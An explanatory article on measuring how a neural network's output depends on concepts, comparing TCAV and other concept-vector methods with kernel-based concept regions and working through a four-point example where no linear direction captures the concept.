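# Measuring how a neural network's output depends on a concept that is not a linear direction

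## What it means for an output to be sensitive to a concept

Concept-based interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that explains the behaviour of neural networks in terms a person would use. An image classifier receives a photograph as a grid of pixel values, and its intermediate results are long lists of numbers without names. People describe the same photograph with words such as "striped", "furry" or "outdoors". Researchers in this field try to relate the numbers to these words and to measure, for example, how much a network's score for "zebra" depends on stripes.

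Earlier methods measured sensitivity to individual pixels. A saliency map, for instance, shows how fast a class score changes as each pixel gets brighter or darker, but the importance of a single pixel usually means little to a reader, as Li points out in *Detecting Concepts*. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) instead measured sensitivity to a concept the user chooses. They represented the concept as a direction in the space of the network's internal values and measured how the class score responds to a small step in that direction. This approach suits a concept whose examples all lie on one side of a flat boundary. Some concepts may instead occupy several separate clusters or a curved surface, which no single direction describes. Other methods aim to measure sensitivity to these concepts.

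### Layers, gradients and directional derivatives

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and combines them, using weights fixed during training, into a new list for the next stage. The numbers that a chosen layer produces for an input x are its activations, and together they form a vector h, the representation of x. Cutting the network at this layer gives two functions. The function g maps the input to its representation, h = g(x), and l maps the representation to the output. The whole network is f = l∘g, or f(x) = l(g(x)). The analyst chooses where to cut, and the findings can differ from layer to layer.

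Suppose for now that l returns a single number, such as the score for "zebra". Its gradient at h, written ∇l(h), lists how fast that number changes with each coordinate of h, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. For any other direction, given by a vector v of length one, the rate of change is the directional derivative:

S = lim(ε→0) [l(h + εv) − l(h)] / ε = ∇l(h) · v

When v stands for a concept, Kim and colleagues call this quantity the conceptual sensitivity. Its sign depends only on the angle between v and the gradient, and is positive below 90 degrees and negative above. Because it is a rate of change at one representation, it doesn't measure the effect of a long step. The step also takes place inside the network, and the formula relies on the unchecked assumption that painting stripes onto the photograph would move h along v.

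For each class, the analyst must also decide whether to differentiate the logit, which is the raw class score, or the probability the network computes from the logits. Kim and colleagues use the logit. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, use the probability. The two derivatives can have opposite signs. For example, a step toward stripes could plausibly raise the zebra logit a little and the tiger logit a lot. The probability of "zebra" can then fall, because the probabilities have to sum to one.

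### Concept sets, probes and kernels

Analysts define a concept such as "striped" with examples rather than a formula. They collect positives that show the concept and negatives that do not. Kim and colleagues worked with sets as small as 30 images from a search engine, and the concept did not have to appear among the network's training labels. For negatives, they suggest random photographs, a few of which may happen to contain stripes. Crabbé and van der Schaar use negatives that lack the concept, in equal number to the positives. In both cases, the method has no definition of the concept beyond the two sets, so carelessly chosen examples define it poorly.

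A probe is a second, usually small classifier trained to predict the concept from h while the original network stays fixed. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, emphasizes that its accuracy depends on the network, the data that trained the network, the probe's design and the examples that trained the probe. The simplest design is the linear probe, which predicts "present" when w·h + b > 0 for some vector w and number b. Its boundary is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more, and w is normal (perpendicular) to it. Two sets of points are linearly separable if some choice of w and b puts every positive on one side and every negative on the other. For finite sets in two dimensions, this is possible exactly when a rubber band stretched around the positives and another stretched around the negatives enclose areas that don't meet.

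A hyperplane can easily separate the training examples when the representation has many coordinates. If n points are in general position in n − 1 or more dimensions, it can separate them under any labelling, even a random one. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), all 148 concepts tested were perfectly separable in training because the layer had far more dimensions than there were examples. Such separation is weak evidence that a concept is a direction, and accuracy on new examples is stronger evidence.

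Methods that give up the flat boundary mostly rely on a kernel. In the description given by *Positive Definite Kernels in Machine Learning* (2009), a kernel κ(h, h′) is a number that measures how similar two points are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

κ(h, h′) = exp(−γ²‖h − h′‖²),

where ‖h − h′‖ is the ordinary distance between the points. It equals 1 when they coincide and shrinks towards 0 as they move apart. The constant γ sets how quickly. With γ = 1, two points at distance 2 have a closeness of about 0.02; with γ = 0.5 the same two points score about 0.37. The distance over which points still count as close is the bandwidth, and a larger γ means a smaller bandwidth. A classifier built on such a kernel judges a new point by its closeness to examples on either side, so its boundary can bend, and it can enclose two separate clusters without claiming the ground between them.

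### Encoded, present, used

People often confuse three questions about concepts in networks. The first is whether a layer encodes the concept, so that someone could recover it from the layer's representations of many different inputs. The second is whether the concept is present in a single input, such as a photograph. The third is whether the output would change if the concept did.

Probes test whether a representation encodes a concept, and even then their results need careful interpretation. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), notes that a complex probe may show that a property is computable from the representation without showing that the representation encodes it in any interesting sense. For example, a flexible enough classifier could learn to detect stripes from raw pixels. One safeguard is the control task, which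 Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. They train the same probe on randomly labelled examples and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. A large difference suggests that the probe has found structure in the representation and has not simply memorised its examples. Belinkov reports that linear probes tend to do well by this measure and nonlinear ones badly. Kernel classifiers are nonlinear, so the same concern applies to them.

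Whether a concept is present depends only on the input. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) defines a concept as a property of the example, unrelated to any model's prediction. A zebra has stripes whichever network processes its image. But a network's representation can be wrong about whether a concept is present. For example, it might group a lion photographed through the shadow of a fence with striped animals. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) summarizes the philosopher Harding's view that activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the model uses that information, and the activations could misrepresent the property.

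A probe's accuracy doesn't measure whether the network uses a concept, because training the probe involves g and the concept sets but never l. If l were replaced with a constant, the output would depend on nothing, but the probe's accuracy would stay the same. Conceptual sensitivity differentiates l, so unlike probe accuracy, it has some claim to measure dependence.

A small experiment in *Best of both worlds* (2021) shows that a concept can be present in the input and encoded in a network's activations without the prediction depending on it. The images contain bars that are horizontal or vertical and red or green, and the network has to predict the orientation. Colour varies independently of orientation, and the network does not rely on it. Its activations still encode both colour and orientation well enough to build a significant concept vector for each.

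A poor probe score also doesn't prove that the output ignores a concept. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid. This kind of network cuts an image into patches and keeps one vector for each patch, plus a summary vector that it uses for the final prediction. To test whether the network used a given vector, Huang and Chang copied it from one image's run into another's and checked whether the predicted count changed. In the last layers, a linear probe could recover the total count from an object's patch with over 90% accuracy, yet swapping that patch's vector did not change the prediction. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse on the same patches, but swapping their vectors did change the prediction. The shapes were synthetic and the task was narrow, but the pattern held across 20 image pairs.

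Language models show a milder mismatch between the features that align with a probe and those that affect the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They broke the representation into 16,384 component features and ranked them by alignment with the probe, then by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to each. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. That is about twenty times the overlap expected by chance, but the probe was still a poor guide to which features mattered. Deleting 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 that ranked high only on probe alignment and 1% for 16 random features.

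Barez and colleagues turn such findings into a working rule. Probing is a sound way to establish that a layer encodes something and to generate hypotheses, and an unsound way to claim that the model uses it. They extend the caution to concept vectors, which in their view give no causal evidence in general. (Their phrase "information presence" refers to encoding in the layer, not to stripes in a particular photograph.)

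### Why separable classes need not give separable concepts

There is a good reason to expect classes to be linearly separable near the end of a classifier. In the common design, the last step computes a score α_k·h + β_k for each class k, where the vector α_k and the number β_k are learned weights, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The network is undecided between lion and tiger where their scores are equal, that is, where

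(α_Lion − α_Tiger)·h + (β_Lion − β_Tiger) = 0.

This is the equation of a hyperplane. The network can therefore classify well only if g arranges the representations so that hyperplanes divide the classes, and training pushes g to do so.

Nothing pushes the network to make stripes linearly separable, as Crabbé and van der Schaar argue with a classifier for tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Only tigers and zebras are striped, and the network gets no labels for stripes. Put the four classes at the corners of a square, with tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). Let each class's weight vector α_k equal its own corner and each bias β_k be zero. A tiger then scores 2 for "tiger", 0 for "lion", 0 for "cow" and −2 for "zebra". The other three animals also score highest for their own class, so the classifier gets all four right. But the striped animals are at opposite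 corners, so no line can separate them from the plain ones.

The proof takes two additions. Suppose a line w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b = 0 did separate them, with the striped corners on the positive side. Then

- (1, 1) and (−1, −1) require w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0, which add up to 2b > 0;
- (1, −1) and (−1, 1) require w₁ − w₂ + b < 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, which add up to 2b < 0.

No number b satisfies both conditions. The rubber-band test gives the same result, because the segment joining the positives crosses the segment joining the negatives at the origin. A line can classify at most three of the four corners correctly.

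The layout is a possibility, and the example does not establish that trained networks often adopt it. A layer with even one more coordinate could lift two of the corners and make the concept separable again. Still, the square is the smallest case in which a concept is plainly there in the geometry and a linear probe misses it, and it is small enough to work through by hand. For that purpose, keep the four points as the concept set, with positives at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and negatives at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and replace the four class scores with a single output,

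l(h) = h₁·h₂.

This output is +1 at both positives and −1 at both negatives, so it follows the concept exactly on these points, and a sound measure of dependence should reflect that. Its gradient is ∇l(h) = (h₂, h₁), which equals (1, 1) at the first positive and (−1, −1) at the second. A small step in the direction (1, 1) therefore raises the output at the first positive and lowers it at the second.

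### Four answers

Papers differ on what mathematical object should represent a concept. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts from activations, allows any geometric object, including flat subspaces and curved surfaces. The curved versions it considers so far handle only concepts with ordered values, such as days or years. For a yes-or-no concept like stripes, there are four competing proposals. Kim and colleagues represent the concept as a direction, the normal to a linear probe's decision boundary. Crabbé and van der Schaar represent it as a region, the part of the representation space that a kernel classifier labels positive. The Concept Gradient method represents it as a function c(h) of the representation h, and uses the chain rule to differentiate the output with respect to c. A fourth approach trains a nonlinear predictor of the concept, then uses the predictor's gradients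 to find the few directions that matter most.

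## The view that a concept is one direction

Kim and colleagues used conceptual sensitivity to build Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a procedure that gives one number for each pair of concept and class. Much of the later work either fixes one of TCAV's steps or replaces the direction that represents the concept.

### From a probe to a score

To measure how "zebra" depends on stripes, the analyst chooses a layer and takes five steps:

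1. Compute the representations of the positives and negatives, and train a linear probe to tell them apart.
2. Take the probe's normal, pointing towards the positives, and scale it to length one. This vector v is the concept activation vector (CAV).
3. For every zebra image x, compute the conceptual sensitivity S(x) = ∇l(h) · v, where l gives the zebra logit.
4. Divide the number of zebra images with S(x) > 0 by the number of all zebra images. The result is the TCAV score.
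5. Repeat with new random negatives, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the scores differ from 0.5 on average.

A score of 0.9 means that a small step along v would raise the zebra logit for 90% of the zebra images. The score uses only the sign of S, so it doesn't measure how much stripes contribute to the logit. A class scores 1 if the step raises its logit for every image in the class, even slightly.

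The fifth step is a test that guards against meaningless vectors. Any two sets of images yield a vector, even if both sets are random. Over many runs, vectors from random sets should raise the logit about as often as they lower it. In one layer of an image classifier, "dotted" got a high score for zebras, and the test removed it.

Kim and colleagues checked the TCAV scores on a problem where they roughly knew the answer. They wrote captions onto photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions of the data with different shares of wrong captions. A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both, so they measured its accuracy on photographs without captions to find out which it used. All four networks recognised cabs mainly by the picture, and the TCAV scores were consistent with this. For cucumbers, the picture concept's score and the accuracy without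 captions both rose as the captions became less reliable. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps of the same networks picked the more important of the two concepts 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

### Probe normals and mean differences

There are three common recipes for v. The first is the normal of a probe, as in TCAV. The mean difference is simpler and needs no training: it is the average representation of the positives minus that of the negatives. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, proposed a pattern vector, which reverses the probe's task. A probe predicts the label t from h. They instead predict h from t, fitting h ≈ tv + b by least squares, which gives

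v = Cov(h, t) / Var(t).

With labels of 0 and 1, this equals the mean difference, so for a yes-or-no concept the choice is between the mean difference and the probe normal.

The two can point in different directions because a probe's only task is to separate the examples. Suppose that stripes shift the representation by (1, 0), and that the brightness of a photograph, which has nothing to do with stripes, pushes both coordinates up or down together. Let each coordinate have variance 1 within each group, and let the covariance between them be 0.5. A probe with weights (1, w) scores the striped photographs higher than the plain ones by 1 on average, whatever w is. The variance of its scores within each group is

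1 + w + w²,

which is smallest at w = −½, where it equals ¾. The second coordinate contains no information about stripes by itself, but subtracting half of it cancels some of the brightness. A probe that looks for the cleanest separation thus prefers (1, −½), which is 27 degrees away from the direction in which stripes move h. The mean difference stays at (1, 0) apart from sampling error, because brightness averages out in both groups. Pahde and colleagues prove that correlated noise tilts logistic regression and support vector machines, two common kinds of linear probe, in this way.

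The tilt can produce a false result. Let the output be l(h) = h₂, which a shift of (1, 0) leaves unchanged. The probe normal, scaled to length one, is about (0.89, −0.45), so S = −0.45 for every input and the TCAV score is 0. An analyst would conclude that stripes always lower the output. The significance test would not rule out this result, because the tilt recurs in every run.

To measure the tilt in real networks, Pahde and colleagues made pairs of images with and without a concept, such as a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion. They took the difference between the representations of the two images in each pair as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of an image network, and on three datasets, the pattern vector was closer to this direction than the probe normal was. The probe normal was better at separating images with the concept from those without it.

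They also trained networks on synthetic birds whose class depends on a single body part, such as the beak, so an accurate network has to use that part. In two of three networks, pattern vectors gave the most extreme score possible and probe normals did not. In the third, every method gave that score. They also trained a network to treat timestamps as a sign of melanoma, then used concept vectors to retrain it not to. On test images that all had a timestamp, accuracy was 28% before the correction, 36% after a correction with the usual probe normal and 69% after one with the pattern vector. The gain over probe normals was much smaller in the other networks they corrected.

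How much the two vectors differ depends partly on how the analyst trains the probe. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, show that a least-squares probe is nearly proportional to the mean difference when there are equally many positives and negatives and a heavy penalty on large weights. This may partly explain why Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that different methods gave very similar vectors.

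### Concepts that come in degrees

Pathologists grade breast tumours partly by the size and texture of cell nuclei, which vary continuously. For such concepts, *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* (Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller, 2018) fits the measured values as a linear function of h by least squares and uses the vector of coefficients as v. Because this fit predicts the concept from the representation, correlated noise can change the direction of v, as it does with a probe.

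They also propose a score that takes magnitudes into account,

Br = R² · (μ̂/σ̂),

where R² is the share of the concept's variation that the fit explains, and μ̂ and σ̂ are the mean and standard deviation of S over the test images. Their example was a network that detects tumour tissue. One measure of nuclear shape had such an unstable fit that its vector may have been random. Its TCAV score still differed from 0.5 (p = 0.01), while its Br score did not differ from 0 (p = 1.0).

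### Taking a longer step

Robust CAV, a method from Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, takes a step of fixed length α along v and records the change in the class probability:

s(x) = l(h + αv) − l(h) ≈ α ∇l(h)·v + (α²/2) vᵀHv.

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of l at h. TCAV uses only the first term on the right, and s(x) includes the second and all higher ones. The method therefore allows for nonlinearity between the representation and the output, but the concept is still a single direction.

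To create a test with known answers, Pfau and colleagues raised the contrast of the cancerous images in a set of lymph-node images, then trained a network on the set so that contrast became a cue for cancer. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and recorded how much the prediction moved. Given two images, Robust CAV correctly identified the more sensitive one 92% of the time. TCAV's sensitivities were right 45% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. On pictures of clothes with artificial textures, Robust CAV was right 64% of the time and TCAV 53%. TCAV did better in later layers of the lymph-node network, at about 70%, but was still less accurate than Robust CAV.

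TCAV's linear approximation probably explains little of the gap, although Pfau and colleagues consider it the cause. In their tests on the layer where TCAV got 45%, Robust CAV still got 81% with a step a hundred times shorter than usual. Between those two step lengths, the average change in probability grew in proportion to the step, as it would if the output were linear. Another possible cause is how they scored TCAV. They describe the score as the cosine similarity between the gradient and v, which discards the gradient's length, and that length matters when ranking images by sensitivity.

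Their second change was to the significance test. They shuffle the labels of the concept set, retrain the vector many times, and measure how often a vector trained on shuffled labels scores as extremely as the real one. To count false alarms, they chose pairs of concept and class that seemed unrelated, such as texture and great white sharks. TCAV with its t-test gave a significant result in every layer they tried. With the shuffling test, TCAV's false-alarm rate on sharks fell to 60%. Robust CAV's was 13%, or zero after a correction for testing several layers. These rates are estimates, because nobody knows for certain that the network ignores texture when it classifies sharks.

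Pfau and colleagues also checked how well any single direction could fit. They computed how each change of texture or contrast shifted the representation, then found the one direction that best reproduced all the shifts. By their measure of accuracy, this direction reached at most 44% for the clothing textures, but 80% or more for contrast in the two deepest layers they tested. They conclude that textures do not shift all the representations in the same way, so no concept vector can work well for them.

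### How stable the vector and the score are

TCAV draws new negatives on each run, so its score may be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. Wenkmann and Garreau studied how this variation depends on the number N of random negatives when the positives stay the same. Under mild assumptions, the vector v_N from a logistic-regression probe converges to a limit v_∞, and √N(v_N − v_∞) approaches a normal distribution as N grows. The variance of the vector therefore falls as 1/N. They confirmed this rate on image, tabular and text data, and on models that combine images with text. The sensitivity S is linear in v, so its variance also falls as 1/N.

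The variance of the TCAV score often does not fall as N grows. If an image's sensitivity to v_∞ is exactly zero, the sensitivity computed from v_N is noise around zero, so it is equally likely to be positive or negative however large N is. In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the variance of the score stayed roughly constant as N rose from 10 to 300.

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) gives a model that helps to interpret this plateau. The model treats the sensitivity of one image as normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ²/N. The sensitivity is then positive with probability p = Φ(√N μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and the image's vote has variance p(1 − p). If μ = 0, the vote's variance is ¼ for every N. For any other μ, it approaches zero as N grows, but this can happen slowly. With μ/σ = 0.02, for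 example, it is still 0.23 at N = 300. Some of the observed plateaus may therefore be slow declines.

Averaging the score over s independent runs divides its variance by s. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore advise analysts who want a stable score to split a fixed number of negative examples over many modest-sized runs. For a stable vector, they recommend putting all the negative examples into one run and using the mean difference, which had the lowest variance for a given computing time.

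*α-TCAV* disputes the advice to split. Each of the smaller runs has a noisier vector, which pulls the expected score towards 0.5. Schnoor and colleagues instead fit one vector on all the data and replace the yes-or-no vote of each image with a graded one:

score = (1/m) Σᵢ Φ(κ S(xᵢ)/τᵢ), with τᵢ² = ∇l(hᵢ)ᵀ C ∇l(hᵢ).

Here m is the number of images in the class, C is the estimated covariance of the vector, and τᵢ is the resulting standard error of image i's sensitivity. With κ = 1, an image whose sensitivity is one standard error above zero contributes 0.84 rather than 1. If the normal model holds and the analyst has no prior expectation about μ, that contribution is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the score matches the expected average of s ordinary runs, and its variance is no larger.

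In tests on photographs of birds, the graded votes hardly changed the ranking of concepts. The method of computing the reference vector mattered more. Schnoor and colleagues computed one vector from all birds with and without an attribute, and another from comparisons within each species. The two often gave considerably different counts of images with a positive sensitivity. The graded score accounts for uncertainty in estimating v, but not for the possibility that v represents something other than the concept.

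### Negatives, layers and neighbouring concepts

The vector v depends on the choice of negatives as much as on the choice of positives. For example, if v is the mean difference p̄ − n̄, where p̄ and n̄ are the mean representations of the positives and negatives, someone who can choose n̄ freely can produce any vector u by setting n̄ = p̄ − u. In their 2025 paper, Schnoor and colleagues used this dependence to attack TCAV. For each of three classes, they chose a sign and optimised the concept vector so that few sensitivities had that sign. In a small image classifier, this shifted both the sensitivities and the TCAV scores. The attack is a worst case because it works on representations rather than images. Still, TCAV users rarely have a principled reason for preferring one set of random photographs to another.

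Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) show in *Explaining Explainability* that the layer matters too. They call a vector in one layer and a vector in a later layer consistent if adding each to its own layer has the same effect on the later layer for every input. Common network components, such as the rectified linear unit, make this impossible. The rectified linear unit replaces negative numbers with zero, so adding 1 to a coordinate of −3 doesn't change the result, while adding 1 to a coordinate of 2 raises it by 1. The same step in the earlier layer therefore produces different steps in the later one, depending on the input.

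This can reverse a conclusion. On synthetic images of coloured shapes, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next. Linear probes detected the shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer, so poor encoding does not explain the contradiction. In a standard photograph classifier, stripes appeared to have a positive influence on "tiger" in a late layer and no effect in earlier ones. At the end of a network, where each logit is a linear function of h, the gradient is the same for every image, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

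Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers. *GCAV* (2025) fuses the vectors of several layers into one global vector, which removes the disagreement between layers but does not ensure that the shared result is correct.

A concept vector can also represent more than the concept it is named for. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on images in which triangles were the only red shapes. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" then pointed in partly similar directions, so moving along one also meant moving partly along the other. "Red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although that class depends only on stripes and shape. The network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, so it probably did not use colour. Nicolson and colleagues call such vectors entangled, and a reader cannot detect the entanglement from the TCAV score alone.

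### The case for a direction

Several of these problems would also affect a kernel classifier. It learns from the same examples, so badly chosen negatives or correlated concepts would mislead it too. A single direction has few parameters to estimate, and Kim and colleagues got plausible results even with their 30-image sets. For "dumbbell", they found that arms mattered more than the other concepts they tried. This is consistent with earlier pictures of what the network had learned, which showed a dumbbell with an arm attached.

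The vector is also reusable. Once an analyst has it, testing each new class or image takes one gradient and one dot product. Researchers add concept vectors to a language model's activations to steer the text it generates, and subtract them to suppress a trait. Pahde and colleagues used them to remove a shortcut from a trained network. All of these uses need a vector, which a region of representation space does not directly provide.

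The statistics of concept vectors are also well developed. Analysts know how quickly the vector converges as they add examples, and under a Gaussian model they can calculate the probability that each sensitivity is positive or negative. If a concept shifts every representation in about the same direction, the mean difference estimates that shift from a modest number of examples, so there is little reason to use a more complicated method.

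### Four points without a direction

The four-point example does not meet this condition. The positives at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the negatives at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both have mean (0, 0), so the mean difference and the pattern vector are zero.

A probe does no better. Replacing every h with −h swaps the two positives with each other and the two negatives with each other, so the weights w and −w fit the data equally well. The usual training losses are convex, so the average of w and −w, which is the zero vector, fits at least as well as either. With the usual penalty on large weights, the zero vector is the only solution, and it has no direction.

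Real examples scatter, so the computed vector will almost never be exactly zero. Suppose the analyst draws n positives, each equally likely to come from either striped corner, and n negatives from the plain corners in the same way. Schnoor and colleagues show in general that the mean difference has covariance Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂, where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariances of the two groups and n₁ and n₂ are their sizes. For points exactly at the corners, this gives

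(1/n) [[1, 1], [1, 1]] + (1/n) [[1, −1], [−1, 1]] = (2/n) [[1, 0], [0, 1]].

The expected vector is zero and the noise is equally strong in every direction. With 50 examples on each side, each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.2. With more examples, the raw vector gets shorter and its variance falls as 1/n, as the theory predicts. But TCAV rescales the vector to length one, and its direction remains as random as before.

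The score is uninformative whichever direction the noise produces. Since l(h) = h₁h₂ has gradients (1, 1) and (−1, −1) at the positives, the sensitivities are v₁ + v₂ and −(v₁ + v₂). Unless both are zero, exactly one is positive, and the TCAV score over the two positives is 0.5 in every run. An analyst would conclude that the concept has no consistent influence on an output that tracks it perfectly. If 70% of the class were at the first corner, the score would be 0.7 or 0.3, depending on the noise. The graded votes of *α-TCAV* still give 0.5 for two balanced corners, because Φ(t) + Φ(−t) = 1.

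A longer step makes the result depend on the noise even when the corners are balanced. With α = 4, if v happens to point along (1, 1), the step raises the output at both positives, by about 13.7 at one and 2.3 at the other, because it moves the second point through the origin to the other side. If v points along (1, −1), the same step lowers the output by 8 at both. Robust CAV would give a strong positive influence in the first case and a strong negative influence in the second.

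An analyst could detect the problem by measuring accuracy on new examples. For almost any v, the line through the origin perpendicular to v classifies exactly two of the four corners correctly, so accuracy would be 50%. The analyst could then discard the vector, but would have no measure of how the output depends on the concept.

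## The view that a concept is a region: kernel classifiers and concept density

Although no line separates the four points, each striped animal lies among other striped animals. Crabbé and van der Schaar treat this local agreement as evidence that a layer encodes the concept, so the concept's region may consist of several separate pieces.

### The smoothness assumption

Their framework replaces linear separability with an assumption from semi-supervised learning, a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm extends a few known labels to nearby unlabelled examples. A layer encodes a concept if its representation space splits into two regions such that

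- most positives fall in one region, the concept activation region (CAR), and most negatives in the other;
- two points that are close together in a densely populated part of the space belong to the same region.

Crabbé and van der Schaar describe linear separability as the special case in which a hyperplane divides the regions. Strictly, the hyperplane must also run through a sparsely populated gap. A hyperplane that cuts through a dense cluster can separate the examples perfectly and still violate this second condition.

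The assumption sets no thresholds for "most", "close" or "densely populated". In practice, analysts fit a classifier to the concept set and measure its accuracy on new examples.

### Concept density

Let hₙ⁺ and hₙ⁻ be the representations of the n-th positive and the n-th negative, with N of each. The concept density at a point h is its average closeness to the positives minus its average closeness to the negatives:

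ρ(h) = (1/N) Σₙ κ(h, hₙ⁺) − (1/N) Σₙ κ(h, hₙ⁻).

Unlike an ordinary density, ρ can be negative. With a Gaussian kernel it lies between −1 and 1. A value near zero does not by itself show whether the input is ambiguous, with nearby positives and negatives balancing each other, or unfamiliar, with h far from all the examples.

With the linear kernel κ(h, h′) = h·h′, the density becomes h·(p̄ − n̄), which is the projection of h onto the mean difference. For the four points, this is zero everywhere. The Gaussian kernel instead gives

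ρ(h) = 2 exp(−γ²(‖h‖² + 2)) · sinh(2γ²h₁) · sinh(2γ²h₂).

The function sinh has the same sign as its argument, so ρ has the same sign as the output l(h) = h₁h₂ everywhere, whatever the bandwidth. However, the size of ρ does not match the size of the output. With γ = 0.5, ρ is 0.20 at the striped corners and −0.20 at the plain ones. At (3, 3), the output is 9, but ρ is only 0.06 because there are no examples nearby.

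### Two ways to draw the region

The simplest classifier assigns h to the concept when ρ(h) > 0. Statisticians call it a Parzen window classifier, and it has a geometric interpretation. A kernel of the usual kind is a dot product, κ(h, h′) = φ(h)·φ(h′), where φ maps representations into a larger space called the feature space. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of φ over the positives and the negatives, then ρ(h) = φ(h)·(μ₊ − μ₋). *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) describes the Parzen classifier as one that compares the distances from φ(h) to the two averages. Expanding the squared distances shows that μ₊ is closer when

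ρ(h) + ½(‖μ₋‖² − ‖μ₊‖²) > 0.

Crabbé and van der Schaar leave out the constant. *Kernel methods in machine learning* points out that it is zero if the two averages are equally far from the origin. The constant matters when one set is much more tightly clustered than the other, as photographs of zebras might be compared with random photographs. In that case ‖μ₊‖² is larger, and the nearest-average rule requires the density to exceed a positive threshold, not just zero.

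Each evaluation of ρ compares h with all 2N examples, which is slow for large concept sets. To define the region, Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore use a support vector classifier, which gives many examples a weight of zero. The two classifiers assign h to the concept under these conditions:

- Parzen window: (1/N) Σₙ κ(h, hₙ⁺) − (1/N) Σₙ κ(h, hₙ⁻) > 0
- Support vector: Σₙ aₙ κ(h, hₙ⁺) − Σₙ a′ₙ κ(h, hₙ⁻) + β > 0

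The Parzen classifier has no constant term and gives every example the weight 1/N. Training the support vector classifier means choosing non-negative weights aₙ and a′ₙ that maximise

Σₙ (aₙ + a′ₙ) − ½ ‖Σₙ aₙ φ(hₙ⁺) − Σₙ a′ₙ φ(hₙ⁻)‖²,

subject to Σₙ aₙ = Σₙ a′ₙ. The squared norm expands into kernel values, so the software never has to compute φ. Examples well inside their own region get a weight of zero. Those near the boundary or on the wrong side of it keep a positive weight, and they are the support vectors. In practice there is also an upper limit C on each weight, which prevents a few mislabelled examples from dominating. The default in scikit-learn, the software library that Crabbé and van der Schaar used, is C = 1.

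The weights can change the result. Suppose that 90 of 100 positives are at (1, 1) and only 10 at (−1, −1), while 100 negatives are split evenly between the plain corners. With γ = 0.5, the density at the rarer striped corner is

0.1 + 0.9e⁻² − e⁻¹ ≈ −0.15,

so the Parzen classifier labels this corner as plain. The support vector classifier gives each corner a total weight of about 2.5, regardless of how many examples are there. Each rare positive then counts nine times as much as a common one on average, and the classifier labels all four corners correctly. A narrower kernel also solves the problem: with γ = 1, the density at the rare corner is 0.08.

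With a linear kernel, the Parzen classifier uses the mean difference and the support vector classifier uses the normal of a linear probe. Choosing between the two classifiers is therefore the same as the earlier choice between mean differences and probe normals, but made in the kernel's feature space. *Kernel methods in machine learning* notes that both boundaries are hyperplanes in that space and that their normals usually differ considerably. Correlated noise tilts linear probes, and it could presumably tilt the support vector boundary in the feature space too.

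### The density as a witness function

The formula for ρ also appears in a statistical test for whether two samples come from the same distribution. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, look for the function whose average differs most between the samples. They consider functions of the form f(h) = w·φ(h) with ‖w‖ ≤ 1, a limit that keeps f from growing without bound. With the positives and negatives as the two samples, the difference in averages is

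w·(μ₊ − μ₋) ≤ ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖,

with equality when w points along μ₊ − μ₋. This largest possible difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), and the function that attains it is the witness function. At h it equals φ(h)·(μ₊ − μ₋)/‖μ₊ − μ₋‖, which is ρ(h)/MMD. The concept density is therefore the witness function multiplied by a positive constant.

The average of ρ over the positives minus its average over the negatives therefore equals MMD². For the four points with γ = 0.5, this difference is 0.20 − (−0.20) = 0.40. An analyst can use Gretton and colleagues' test to check whether such a value is larger than chance would produce.

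The choice of kernel determines which differences ρ can detect. With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, the MMD is zero only if positives and negatives have the same distribution. The linear kernel misses any difference that leaves the means equal, as in the four-point example. A degree-two polynomial kernel misses differences between distributions that share a mean and a variance.

The witness function shows where two distributions differ, after smoothing by the kernel. Gretton and colleagues illustrate this with a bell curve and a more sharply peaked distribution that have the same mean and variance. The function's sign depends on which distribution is denser, and its size reflects the difference as far as its smoothness allows. *Two-sample Statistics Based on Anisotropic Kernels* (2017) cautions that the witness function does not estimate the difference between the two densities. For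 example, if a thin band of negatives runs through a region of positives, ρ can stay positive inside the band when the bandwidth is wider than the band.

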